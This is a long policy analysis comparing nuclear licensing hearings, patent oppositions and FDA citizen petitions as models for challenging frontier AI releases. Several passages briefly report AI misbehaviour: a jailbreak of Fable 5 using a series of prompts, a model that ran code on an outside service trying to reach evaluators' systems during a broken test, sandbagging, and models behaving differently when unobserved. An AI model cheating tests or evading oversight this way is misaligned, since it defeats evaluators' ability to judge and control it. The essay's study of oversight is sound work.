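An applicant can fix a problem before the board rules on it, as the owner of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey did. In 2005 the company applied to run the reactor for another 20 years. Water had corroded the lower part of the steel shell around the reactor during the 1980s. Citizens' groups objected that the application contained no plan to keep measuring the shell's thickness there, and in early 2006 a board agreed to hear the objection.

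The company then promised new ultrasonic measurements, so the board dismissed the contention as moot. The groups filed a second, arguing that the measurements would be too infrequent. By the hearing in September 2007, the company had shortened the planned interval from ten years to four. The board ruled for the company, and the NRC renewed the licence in 2009.

Counted by rulings, the groups lost twice, but the plant ended up with more frequent inspections than its owner had first proposed. The groups don't deserve all the credit, because the NRC's staff and the advisory committee were examining the same corrosion. But the company made its first promise within weeks of the board admitting the contention.

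Other cases changed more. After a contested review in the 1970s found too many people living near Newbold Island, New Jersey, the utility moved its planned reactors to Hope Creek. During the review of Hope Creek, someone who was not a formal intervenor pointed out that ships carrying liquefied natural gas regularly passed the site, which caused the regulator some concern. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence to the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality control. An appeal board reopened the case, and the licensing board approved the plant that October after hearing the results of a large reinspection.

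Intervenors probably had their greatest influence through general rules. In Calvert Cliffs, a 1971 case about a plant in Maryland, opponents persuaded a federal appeals court that the AEC had to do its own environmental reviews. Licensing then stopped for 18 months, according to one historical account that Benson cites. Objections to emergency cooling systems, which keep a reactor's core from overheating in an accident, led to a 1972 rulemaking with some 20,000 pages of testimony. The AEC adopted new criteria and, unusually, applied them to reactors that already had licences. The owner of Indian Point 1 in New York shut it down rather than pay for a new cooling system.

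Hearings could also concentrate on the wrong danger. Intervenors at the second Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania pursued the risk of a heavy aircraft crashing into it. The accident there in March 1979 began with a fault in the water supply and a valve that stuck open, and the operators misunderstood what was happening.

### Were intervenors to blame for the delays?

The average time to get a construction permit rose from 13 months for applications filed in 1966 to almost 38 months for those filed in 1970. Over about a decade, the time to plan, license and build a plant rose from 6 or 7 years to 10 or 11, according to Ehrlich's *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (1979), a report for the Congressional Budget Office.

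Cohen cites estimates that each month of delay added between a third and somewhat more than two-thirds of one per cent to the cost of construction. At those rates, the 11 months associated with accident issues would have added roughly 4% to 8%. In her doctoral thesis, Cohen (1979) found that certain interventions caused major delays and raised costs by up to 10% without forcing any major change to the plant's design. Critics of hearings could cite this finding, even though defenders cite her article.

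In *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the law firm Orrick criticizes the hearings as formalistic, lengthy and costly, and argues that they have sometimes led to long litigation over issues with little bearing on safety or the environment. The NRC also concedes that its hearings sometimes ran well past their planned milestones.

Other accounts from the period put less of the blame on intervenors. Quirk and Terasawa (1981), in *Nuclear regulation*, found that before 1972 bottlenecks at suppliers matched those in licensing, and that from 1974 onwards utilities caused the delays. The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) noted that attempts to restrict intervenors had failed in Congress partly because they did not address construction problems, supply shortages and agency inefficiency.

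No private intervenor contested the 1974 application for the Hartsville plant in Tennessee, but it still took 32 months. Federal auditors attributed about seven of those months to unnecessary delay. The regulator took 57 days instead of 30 to accept the application as complete, and another 33 days to print a short public notice. The licensing board then started its hearing four months after it should have been ready. Intervenors also slowed the process indirectly, because a court ruling in their cases against other plants stopped the NRC from issuing permits for about three months.

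Cohen and the critics disagree more about what longer licensing achieved than about whether some interventions caused it. Settling that disagreement would require knowing how the plants performed once they were running.

### Did longer reviews lead to safer plants?

Cohen had almost no data on this question in 1979. Benson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, later compared how long each reactor waited for its operating licence with the number of safety incidents it reported each month from 1984 to 2020. Most were minor events, such as unplanned shutdowns, equipment failures and breaches of operating limits. The NRC requires every plant to report these incidents by the same criteria.

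A reactor that spent 1% longer under review reported about 0.4% fewer incidents. A plant reviewed for 44 months would be expected to report about 4% fewer incidents than a similar plant reviewed for 40. The comparison allows for the reactors' technical features, their age, and economic and political conditions while they ran.

Benson does not claim that longer review caused the improvement. Owners who waited longer for a licence also had more time to learn from accidents elsewhere, and they may have differed from other owners in ways the data do not capture. Minor incidents may also be a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown, and meltdowns are too rare for that risk to be measured directly.

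The study also covers review time from any cause, so it provides only indirect evidence about intervenors. Benson measured how many documents each state government filed in the licensing of reactors on its territory. An increase of one standard deviation in filings was associated with a 9% longer wait for an operating licence, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. Among the 43 reactors whose owners applied from 1975 onwards, the figure was 31% and statistically significant. A 9% longer review would mean nearly 4% fewer incidents if extra time due to a state's objections improved safety as much as any other extra time, but nobody has tested that assumption.

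Amendments to the safety analysis predicted delay much better. A typical increase in their number was associated with a 29% longer wait. Many amendments came from requests by the regulator's staff for more information or a better design, so much of any safety benefit may have come from ordinary regulatory review. Intervenors may have made the staff more demanding, as Cohen suspected, but the documents Benson counted cannot show whether they did.

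### Hearings that nobody contests

The Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing for certain licences, including construction permits, even if no outsider objects. In these mandatory hearings, the commissioners or a board question the applicant and the NRC's staff. According to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the NRC has traditionally held them at the end of licensing to check its staff's work.

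The argument for ending uncontested hearings is that they repeat a review two expert bodies have already done, with nobody arguing the other side. They can also delay licensing. In the 1970s, the uncontested application for the Forked River plant in New Jersey took 37 months, 26 of which were spent assembling a licensing board.

Mandatory hearings have occasionally led to new safety requirements. In 2012, after a hearing on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the commissioners required inspection and testing of valves that the emergency cooling system depended on. They approved the licences by four votes to one, with the chairman dissenting because he wanted a binding commitment to safety changes prompted by the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. Senior officials can therefore find gaps without an opponent, though they could also have raised the valve issue at an ordinary meeting.

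The NRC loosened its requirements for mandatory hearings in a rule that took effect in May 2026, and a policy statement the following month simplified the procedure and put more emphasis on early public participation. The NRC cannot abolish mandatory hearings without Congress. According to the trade publication Exchange Monitor (2026), a bill called the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act would abolish them but keep contested hearings.

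### The new rules for contested hearings

The 2024 ADVANCE Act required the NRC to work faster, and a May 2025 executive order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. In March 2026 the agency proposed to finish most contested cases within 8 to 14 months. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) estimated that this would save the public, industry and government a total of $51.7 million over five years.

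Under the proposal, petitioners would have had to argue the merits of their objections in their first filing, before a board decided whether to admit them. This would have let boards dismiss weak objections early. It would also have favoured opponents who could afford experts before they knew whether they would get a hearing. Cohen describes how, in 1974, a poorly advised group at the Catawba plant in South Carolina agreed to a faster hearing without a lawyer, misunderstood the rules of evidence and could not present the material it had collected on radiation.

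The agency dropped the requirement from the final rule, along with a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the rule was published on 3 November and applies to proceedings announced from 3 December. The NRC expects most cases to take about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest less than six. Standing and the basic test for contentions are unchanged, but petitioners must now identify the legal requirement at issue and state whether the application leaves something out or deals with it inadequately. Oyster Creek's opponents objected first to an omission and then to inadequate treatment.

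The NRC kept a modified version of the proposal's "record closure date." After a set completion date, anyone who raises a new issue must meet the stricter test for reopening a closed case. The NRC designed the schedule to leave time for two full rounds of argument, so that intervenors can still respond to new information.

Hearings will also start sooner. Boards generally used to wait for the staff to finish their review before hearing evidence, but they must now begin as soon as practicable after admitting a contention. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, said that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). An early hearing can catch a design flaw while it is still cheap to fix. But intervenors may have to make their case before they can read the staff's completed evaluation, which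 is often the best independent evidence available to them. They will also lose the file of relevant documents that the staff used to provide.

At the same time, the NRC is reducing the role of its independent reviewers. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule that would limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the reviews the law requires and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The agency would no longer have to send the committee applications to extend a reactor's life, such as Oyster Creek's. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

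Cohen thought late-1970s plans to streamline licensing might threaten safety, because the regulator did not yet fully understand the technology. The argument is weaker for a copy of a reactor that has run safely for decades than for the new designs the 2026 reforms are meant to encourage. The first cases under the new rule have barely begun, so nobody can yet tell whether faster hearings will miss more problems.

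### From reactors to AI models

Challengers of frontier models have no licensing board to rule on their objections. The prospect of a ruling gives an applicant a reason to fix a gap in its safety argument, even if the challenger would probably lose. The opponents at Oyster Creek could also read the application and see what was missing from it, whereas AI developers choose how much of their safety argument to publish.

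The timetable would be hard to copy for AI models. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 within six months, so an 11-month hearing on it would have continued long after its successor appeared. A reactor's first operating licence lasts up to 40 years, so a year's delay is costly but bearable, whereas a year could be most of an AI model's commercial life.

Boards also had firmer evidence than AI regulators have. At Oyster Creek, engineers could measure the thickness of the steel with ultrasound and calculate how thick it needed to be. No instrument can measure how a model will behave once it no longer suspects a test. The AEC around 1970 was in a position somewhat closer to that of an AI regulator today. Reactor physics was well understood, but engineers were still learning how whole plants failed, and Cohen thought the regulator had the most trouble developing successful rules on accidents.

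The ban on attacking regulations might cause the most difficulty. Many of the strongest doubts about frontier models, such as whether auditors can detect sandbagging, apply to almost every such model. A board that followed the NRC's practice would rule that these doubts were generic and belonged in a rulemaking. This can work well when the regulator holds a rulemaking, as the AEC did for emergency cooling systems. But no American agency sets binding technical safety standards for frontier models, so a challenger whose objection was too general for one model's hearing would have nowhere else to raise it.

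## Who uses a right to object, and for what?

Objecting to an approval takes money and expertise, so when the law lets anyone object and the approval affects a company's profits, the objector is often a competitor. Decades of records on patents and generic drugs show how competitors use such a right. Patent challengers expose many real errors, though mainly in patents that obstruct their own business. Drug companies have mostly objected to cheaper rivals, and most of their objections have failed.

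### Challenging a patent

A patent gives its owner exclusive rights to a new and non-obvious invention, usually for up to 20 years. The examiner who grants it has limited time and hears mainly from the applicant. In Europe, anyone can file an opposition within nine months of the grant, without showing a personal stake. Three examiners hear both sides and may uphold the patent, narrow it or revoke it.

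The European Patent Office reports that opponents challenged 2.1% of granted patents in 2025 and that a standard case took 19.1 months on average. In 2023 the office revoked 38% of opposed patents, narrowed about 32% and left 30% unchanged, according to Wilson Gunn's *Patent oppositions at the European Patent Office*. Patent owners do worse on appeal. Bardehle Pagenberg's *UPC Fact Check* (2025) counts 696 appeals that the office's appeal boards decided on substance in 2024, of which 60% ended in revocation and 5% left the patent as granted.

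The appeal boards' decisions also give a rough measure of both false approvals and false objections. In 9.9% of cases in 2025, the boards revoked a patent that the first panel had kept because they found the invention too obvious, and they did so for other reasons in smaller shares of cases. In only 1.5% of cases, they restored a patent that the first panel had revoked. By the boards' standard, false approvals outnumber false objections even after a contested hearing.

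The American equivalent, inter partes review, began in 2012. Anyone except the owner can argue that earlier patents or publications disclosed the invention or made it obvious. The challenger must first show a reasonable likelihood of winning on at least one of the patent's claims. If the patent office agrees to hear the case, a panel of judges normally rules within a year. In recent years, the panels have cancelled every claim they ruled on in roughly two-thirds of final decisions. Owners can propose narrower claims but seldom succeed, whereas narrowing is common in Europe. A board ruling on an AI model could also approve it with restrictions, such as limits on who may use it.

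Getting a patent challenge heard in the United States has become much harder. The patent office agreed to hear more than two-thirds of petitions in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Trends in IPR Institution Rates Under Director Squires* (2026). RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* reports that the share fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 23% in the third. The acting director had widened the grounds for refusing petitions regardless of their merits. For example, a petition could be refused because the patent had been in force so long that its owner had "settled expectations". In the fiscal year to June 2026, the office agreed to hear 34% of petitions against electrical and computer patents, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics June 2026* (2026).

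ip fray's *USPTO Director Squires looks at PTAB IPR petitions through national security* explains that the policies were meant to stop serial and abusive challenges. American patents did not become far more reliable within six months, so the fall reflects how petitions are filtered and is little evidence of the quality of the objections. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026) describes a March 2026 memo under which the director also considers the extent to which the products involved are made and sold in the United States, which has even less to do with whether a patent is valid.

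### Contested patents are not typical

Challengers choose valuable patents. The two most opposed European patents of 2025 protect the heart drug Entresto and the diabetes drug Jardiance, according to Mewburn Ellis' *Most opposed patents of 2025*. The economists Dietmar Harhoff and Markus Reitzig found in 2004 that more valuable drug and biotechnology patents were more likely to attract opposition. Challengers also prefer patents they expect to defeat, because losing a case costs money and leaves the patent looking stronger.

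Because of these choices, the outcomes cannot show how many patents are flawed overall. Of 10,000 European patents, opponents would challenge about 210 and, at the 2023 rates, the office would revoke or narrow about 147 of those. If the other 9,790 were flawed at the same 70% rate, about 6,850 bad patents would go unchallenged. At a 10% rate, about 980 would. Similarly, if critics contested only the most prominent AI models and won most of their cases, the results would not show whether the uncontested models were safe.

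Opposition is rarest in digital technology, the field closest to AI. The EPO's opposition rate there was 0.5% in 2025, compared with 8.5% for agriculture and food. Software may become obsolete before a 19-month case ends, and large technology companies that hold patents they could use against one another have reason to avoid starting a dispute. Both explanations could apply to AI developers too.

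A challenger may also give up a good objection in exchange for a private benefit. In the United States, the parties settled between 26% and 32% of the patent challenges that ended in each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025. A company with strong evidence against a patent can accept a cheap licence and drop the case, which leaves the patent in force against everyone else. The European Patent Office can continue a case after the opponent withdraws. An AI board would need the same power, or a rival could trade a safety objection for something it wanted more.

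The best evidence that challenges improve quality comes from a 2020 study of patents by the economists Markus Nagler and Stefan Sorg. Panels hearing a challenge were less likely to revoke a patent if they included the examiner who had granted it. Because staffing often determined whether that examiner took part, Nagler and Sorg could compare inventors who lost a borderline patent with similar inventors who kept theirs. Those who lost filed fewer applications afterwards, and most of the drop was in weak ones. Challenges may therefore deter weak applications as well as correct individual mistakes. At AI companies, the people who approve a release often also judge the objections to it, and like the patent examiners, they may make a reversal less likely.

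### Petitions against generic drugs

A brand-name drug can lose most of its sales within months once generic copies arrive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve each copy, and anyone can file a citizen petition asking it to act or refrain from acting. A brand-name company might petition the FDA to require an extra trial to show that the generic works in the same way. If the FDA delays approval while it considers the petition, the company keeps its monopoly longer.

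Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers University, found that brand-name companies filed 92% of these petitions between 2011 and 2015 and that the FDA denied more than nine in ten, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA*. An earlier study by Carrier and Daryl Wander, covering all citizen petitions to the FDA from 2001 to 2010, put the brand-name share at 68%. Companies that did not make the original drug also use the tactic. Pink Sheet's *Citizen Petitions* (2011) describes the agency's concern about their petitions and about serial petitions from the same firm.

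The FDA's own figures are less one-sided. Its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, which runs to September 2023, counts 265 petitions resolved under the 2007 law described below. The agency denied 71%, granted 4% and granted 22% in part, and petitioners withdrew the rest. In the same table, for the years in Carrier's later study, the agency denied 69% and partly granted 25%, which is close to his figure if partial grants count as denials. About a quarter of petitioners therefore won something, though it may have been only a promise to apply a standard the FDA would have applied anyway.

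Congress tried to curb the tactic in 2007 with a law that lets the FDA delay a generic because of a petition only if it determines that the delay is necessary to protect public health. The agency must also answer the petition within a fixed period, now 150 days. It can immediately reject a petition that is mainly meant to delay and raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face, but a company with competent scientists can usually find some plausible issue.

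Between 2008 and 2015, nine petitions delayed ten approvals, according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016). Those nine were about 5% of the petitions resolved in those years, though the count would miss cases where an official quietly waited to finish answering a petition before approving the drug. Even a 5% chance of delay can make a petition worth filing. Suppose a generic would cost a company $800 million a year in lost sales. A three-month delay is then worth $200 million, and a 5% chance of one is worth $10 million, far more than a petition costs to write.

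Companies now file far fewer of these petitions. FDAnews' *FDA Says 505(q) Petitions Pull Resources From Safety Activities* reports that the agency received 25 in the 2017 fiscal year. It received four in 2023, when none delayed an approval. The FDA thinks its 2019 guidance may have helped, by setting out how the agency would recognise petitions meant to delay and saying it would refer them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But the agency isn't sure what caused the decline or whether it will last.

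The fixed deadline also hurt honest petitioners. It gave petitions against generics priority over others, including some that raised safety concerns, and the FDA met it partly by taking staff off those other petitions. An AI regulator that promised a quick answer to every objection could let a well-funded company delay the handling of everyone else's.

### Rival laboratories as reviewers

AI developers know how to test frontier models, and each may gain if a competitor's launch is delayed. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wants developers to test one another's models. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), recorded in July, he proposed giving competitors a week or two to test each new frontier model before release. They would use an API, which lets them send requests to the model without obtaining a copy of it. They would recommend fixes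 and alert the government only if the developer ignored a serious danger. Musk argued that officials lack the technical understanding to judge a release, while competitors have an incentive to keep one another honest.

Developers had no such arrangement at the time. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum share information about threats but not unreleased models, and that xAI is not a member. In September, Musk added that rivals could warn the public about problems the developer had not fixed, and that the prospect of civil or criminal claims would make such warnings hard to ignore (Infobae, *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI*, 2026). He wanted three or four Chinese companies to take part. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports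 that he admitted competing laboratories had not accepted the idea.

Other leaders support outside testing but want someone other than a competitor to do it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that outside "embedded evaluators" check a company's safety practices. In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the federal government, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both praised that plan and that Anthropic's Jack Clark called it "excellent". In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to evaluate developers' safety frameworks. Those who support testing in principle may still oppose making it compulsory. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores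 accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states.

Musk's example of rival review was Amazon's part in the June shutdown of Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from the model, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and runs some of Anthropic's computing, so it had reasons both to harm and to protect the company. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative or at the government's request, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Amodei reportedly argued that the bypass was narrow. Amazon found a real fault, but its motive is little help in judging how serious the fault was.

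OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Each reported weaknesses in the other's models, such as helping with harmful requests or refusing too many questions. But the exercise covered only models already on sale, so neither company could use it to delay a launch. Lawfare suggests that the companies may have set this limit partly because they feared antitrust regulators. American law restricts agreements between competitors, and letting rivals decide when each may launch could look like such an agreement.

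Rival review could fail by producing too many objections or too few. If each of five rivals independently had a 10% chance (an invented figure) of raising a false alarm about a safe model, 41% of safe models would face at least one. Or all five might object less to one another's models to protect their own next models. A week of API access also wouldn't show rivals the model's internal workings, and the team with only API access failed in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game.

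### Challengers who can't afford a fight

Advocacy groups have less to gain from a delayed launch than competitors do, and much less money to defend themselves. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits while defending against Musk's lawsuit over its conversion to a for-profit company. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home. In it, OpenAI asked about any links to Musk and for private communications about SB 53, then a bill that Encode was supporting.

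OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that it was reasonable to ask who was funding the company's critics and whether they were coordinating with a competitor. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate opponents of its position on SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, objected to the company's demands for information about donors and contacts with journalists. He later said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of its dispute with OpenAI.

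Both sides had reasonable arguments. The drug petitions show why a decision-maker should know whether a competitor is behind an objection, and Encode had intervened in a competitor's case. But communications about a state bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Musk later lost the case at trial, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports. Legal bills and distraction can harm a small group even if it never has to hand over a document.

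Independent researchers often have to try to make a model misbehave to find a flaw, which developers' terms of service may forbid. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a safe harbour, a promise by companies not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but this policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

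Employees know more than either group and have more to lose. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, with their shares at risk. It dropped the practice only after public criticism. SB 53's strongest whistleblower protections cover staff whose jobs involve managing critical safety risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a problem may have less protection.

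### Who pays the challenger?

The source of a challenger's money affects which objections it can afford to investigate and what it risks by raising them.

| Arrangement | Who pays | How the challenger gets the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant funding in Canadian nuclear regulation | Nuclear licence holders, through regulatory fees | Applies before the hearing; an independent committee recommends grants | The regulator decides how much its critics can spend |
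| Intervenor compensation in California utility cases | Utility customers, through their bills | Claims costs afterwards, after showing a substantial contribution to the decision | The challenger must finance the work first and may never recover the cost |
| Reviewer paid by the developer | The developer | Agrees a contract | The reviewer may soften its findings to win the next contract |
| Reviewer paid by donors | Foundations and individuals | Persuades donors | Donors choose the subjects and can stop paying |

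California's method rewards useful objections, but a group without savings may never start, and the state's utilities commission can be slow to pay. Canada's method supports people who investigate carefully and find nothing wrong, a useful result that an outcome-based payment would not reward. However, it also pays for some work that proves useless.

Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat to study what happens when auditors depend on the companies they audit. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some readings taken again. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely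 report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

AI developers could likewise pay into a pool that a public body used to hire and assign reviewers. Hassabis's proposal would do part of this if the standards body, rather than the developer, chose the testers. But the Gujarat auditors also knew that someone might repeat their measurements. A second reviewer can rerun a test of an AI model, but two honest reviewers may disagree about what the result means.

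### Filtering objections

The 2007 drug law targeted the main reason for strategic objections by letting them delay approval only in exceptional cases. An AI regulator could do the same by letting a release go ahead unless an objection met a set standard of seriousness. Honest challengers would then risk having a correct objection upheld too late. That risk is tolerable for a model that the developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but much greater for one whose weights anyone can download.

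Disclosure of interests helps a decision-maker know when to be suspicious. American patent challengers must name the companies behind a petition, and the 2007 law requires petitioners to disclose who is paying them. But in Europe, Mewburn Ellis explains, opponents can in effect stay anonymous by having a lawyer or a shell company file for them. An anonymous objection can still be correct, and the decision-maker can check its evidence whoever sends it. Public disclosure could get an employee fired or a small group's donors subpoenaed. A regulator could avoid much of this harm by requiring challengers to disclose their interests to it in confidence.

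Requiring evidence screens out vague objections, as the NRC does with its test for contentions. This is fair in patent cases because the patent and most of the earlier inventions are public. With frontier models, the developer holds much of the evidence, so the same rule would exclude people who correctly suspect a problem but can't see the test logs. A fairer rule would require as much evidence as the challenger could reasonably obtain. For example, an outsider could show that a published safety case never defines severe harm, while a rival with API access would have to supply a test that others can repeat.

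Fees mostly deter challengers with less money. A European opposition costs roughly €900 to file, whereas the official fees for a full inter partes review exceed $50,000, before either side pays its lawyers. A deposit that challengers lose if they fail has a similar problem. With a $50,000 deposit, a careful nonprofit that is right 40% of the time would lose $30,000 on average, which might be more than it can afford. A company that is right 5% of the time would lose $47,500 on average, far less than the $10 million that a chance of delay was worth in the drug example. A deposit large enough to deter the company would exclude every nonprofit, so the amount would have to depend on the challenger's size or potential gain.

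Penalties for abuse could be better targeted, but they are hard to impose. In 2017 the FTC sued the drug company ViroPharma, alleging that it had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three court cases to delay generic versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. The courts dismissed the suit because ViroPharma had stopped years earlier and the FTC had not shown that the company was about to start again. American law also protects the right to petition the government, so a penalty generally requires proof that the objection had no reasonable basis. Lowering that standard would make abuse easier to punish, but it would also let developers threaten penalties against critics who raise a reasonable doubt and turn out to be wrong.

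## Where does adversarial procedure fit technical evaluation badly?

An honest challenger with good evidence can still win or lose for the wrong reasons if the procedure doesn't suit the question. Trials developed mainly to settle what happened between two parties. Whoever approves a frontier model has to use test results that few people can interpret to judge how a new system will behave among millions of users. American lawyers and scientists argued over a similar problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when agencies used trial-like hearings to rule on reactors, drugs and food additives.

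### Verdicts and estimates

Model tests usually produce a number rather than the ruling for one side that usually ends a hearing. In Anthropic's biology trials of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its second biology threshold. thezvi agrees but wants the company to specify what higher number would have crossed it.

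Two advocates could argue at length over whether 15 days is a lot. A yes-or-no ruling would leave out the most useful information, which is how far the figure had moved and how uncertain it was. A hearing works better if someone sets the threshold before the test, because the parties can then argue about whether the measurement is sound.

Some decisions have no single threshold. *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings* (Boyer, 1972) applies the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's idea of a "polycentric" problem, which has many possible answers that each affect a different set of people. Fuller compared it to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension everywhere. If a court set the price of aluminium, for example, a three-cent rise would affect different makers of steel and plastic than a four-cent rise, so the list of people entitled to a hearing would depend on the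 answer.

The filters on Anthropic's Fable models pose a similar problem. Stricter filters stop more attackers, but they also block more biologists and security engineers doing legitimate work. Each setting harms a different mix of people, most of whom would not be at the hearing.

Boyer also writes that lawyers who can't tell which factors will decide a case are tempted to submit evidence on all of them. By 1971 one railway merger case had produced almost 50,000 pages of transcript and about 100,000 pages of exhibits.

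As a partial answer, he suggests that general rules might solve many of these problems if society had settled its priorities and scientists understood all the relevant variables. Neither is true of frontier AI, but a regulator could decide part of the question in advance, such as how much legitimate biology research a filter may block. A hearing could then decide whether a particular filter stayed within that limit.

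### Experts chosen for their views

Boyer cites a legal textbook's observation that parties often hire experts already known to hold the views the party wants to emphasise. This can mislead a judge even if every expert is honest. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists think a model is safe and 5 think it is not. If each side calls one expert, the judge hears an even split. If the judge instead drew five specialists at random, most of them would think the model is safe more than 99% of the time.

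Telling the judge how many experts hold each view may only partly help. The psychologist Derek Koehler (2016) told people how many experts stood on each side of various questions. Some participants also read a comment from an expert on each side. These participants were worse than the others at distinguishing questions on which experts largely agreed from those on which experts were divided, although both groups had seen the same numbers.

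Which side hires an expert can also change what the expert concludes. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files, and told each one, at random, that the prosecution or the defence was paying. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was smaller on a scale with stricter scoring rules, which suggests that AI evaluators should agree on how to score a test before anyone hires them.

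A tribunal can appoint its own expert, as American courts were increasingly doing when Boyer wrote. But he points out that experts often belong to rival schools of thought, so a neutral appointee may bring one school's assumptions with nobody to challenge them. This is a serious risk in AI safety, where experts may really be evenly divided, as the disagreements among the *TASTE* researchers suggest. Many specialists also work for developers, so following the majority view could favour the companies.

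### Cross-examining a measurement

Cross-examination can expose exaggeration by finding conflicts between a witness's answers and other evidence, including the witness's earlier statements. But it may miss a fault in a test that the tester describes honestly and consistently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. Without that alert or a separate check, a tester could have truthfully told a hearing that the model had failed the task. Running a known solution through the test would have revealed the fault more reliably than questioning the tester.

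Boyer found that opinion was bitterly divided over cross-examining experts. Critics thought cross-examination was slow, expensive and poor at finding errors in technical testimony. A National Academy of Sciences memorandum also predicted that many of the scientists who reviewed drugs for the government would refuse the work if they might have to testify about it.

Defenders replied that questioning brings out the "ifs" and "buts" that an expert leaves out of a written statement. Some thought it more useful for testing forecasts than for establishing past events, because a forecast depends on assumptions that a witness can be made to state. Questioning is also relatively cheap. Sometimes only one or two government scientists have studied a site, and an opponent with little money can build a case only by questioning them.

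This last argument applies well to frontier AI, because a developer's employees are often the only people who ran a test. But outside evaluators can ask the questions in writing, without a lawyer or a hearing. METR's written questions led Anthropic to discover the training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning.

### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, thought adversarial argument could work for science if scientists did the judging. *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public* (Kantrowitz, 1993) describes the "science court" he proposed in 1967 and his efforts to have it tested. A presidential task force took up the idea in the 1970s, and *The Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz, 1976) presented the task force's plan for testing it.

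*Proposed Science Court* describes a procedure in which advocates for each side would state their factual claims and scientists acting as judges would rule on the ones in dispute. A form of cross-examination would expose weak claims. The judges would report what was known and unknown without recommending a policy, and each finding would stand only until new evidence arrived. The plan would avoid two of the usual difficulties of adversarial procedure, because the judges could understand the evidence and could answer "nobody knows".

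Kantrowitz wanted to strictly separate facts from values. Otherwise, he argued, scientists and politicians could both pass off their preferences as expertise. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who supports a modified science court, thinks this separation is a mistake. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she says that people can't sensibly debate the science apart from the policy it will serve, and that Kantrowitz's original plan was fairly elitist.

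Her objection applies to many claims about AI. Deciding whether a model "substantially helps" a novice make a pathogen takes a judgment about how much help is substantial, as well as facts about the model, and that judgment depends on how much danger people will accept. Kantrowitz's approach is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a test contained a bug.

The federal government never set up the much-debated science court. In the late 1970s Minnesota's governor proposed one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides could not agree on its terms, and the idea was never properly tested.

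### Three scientists and a sweetener

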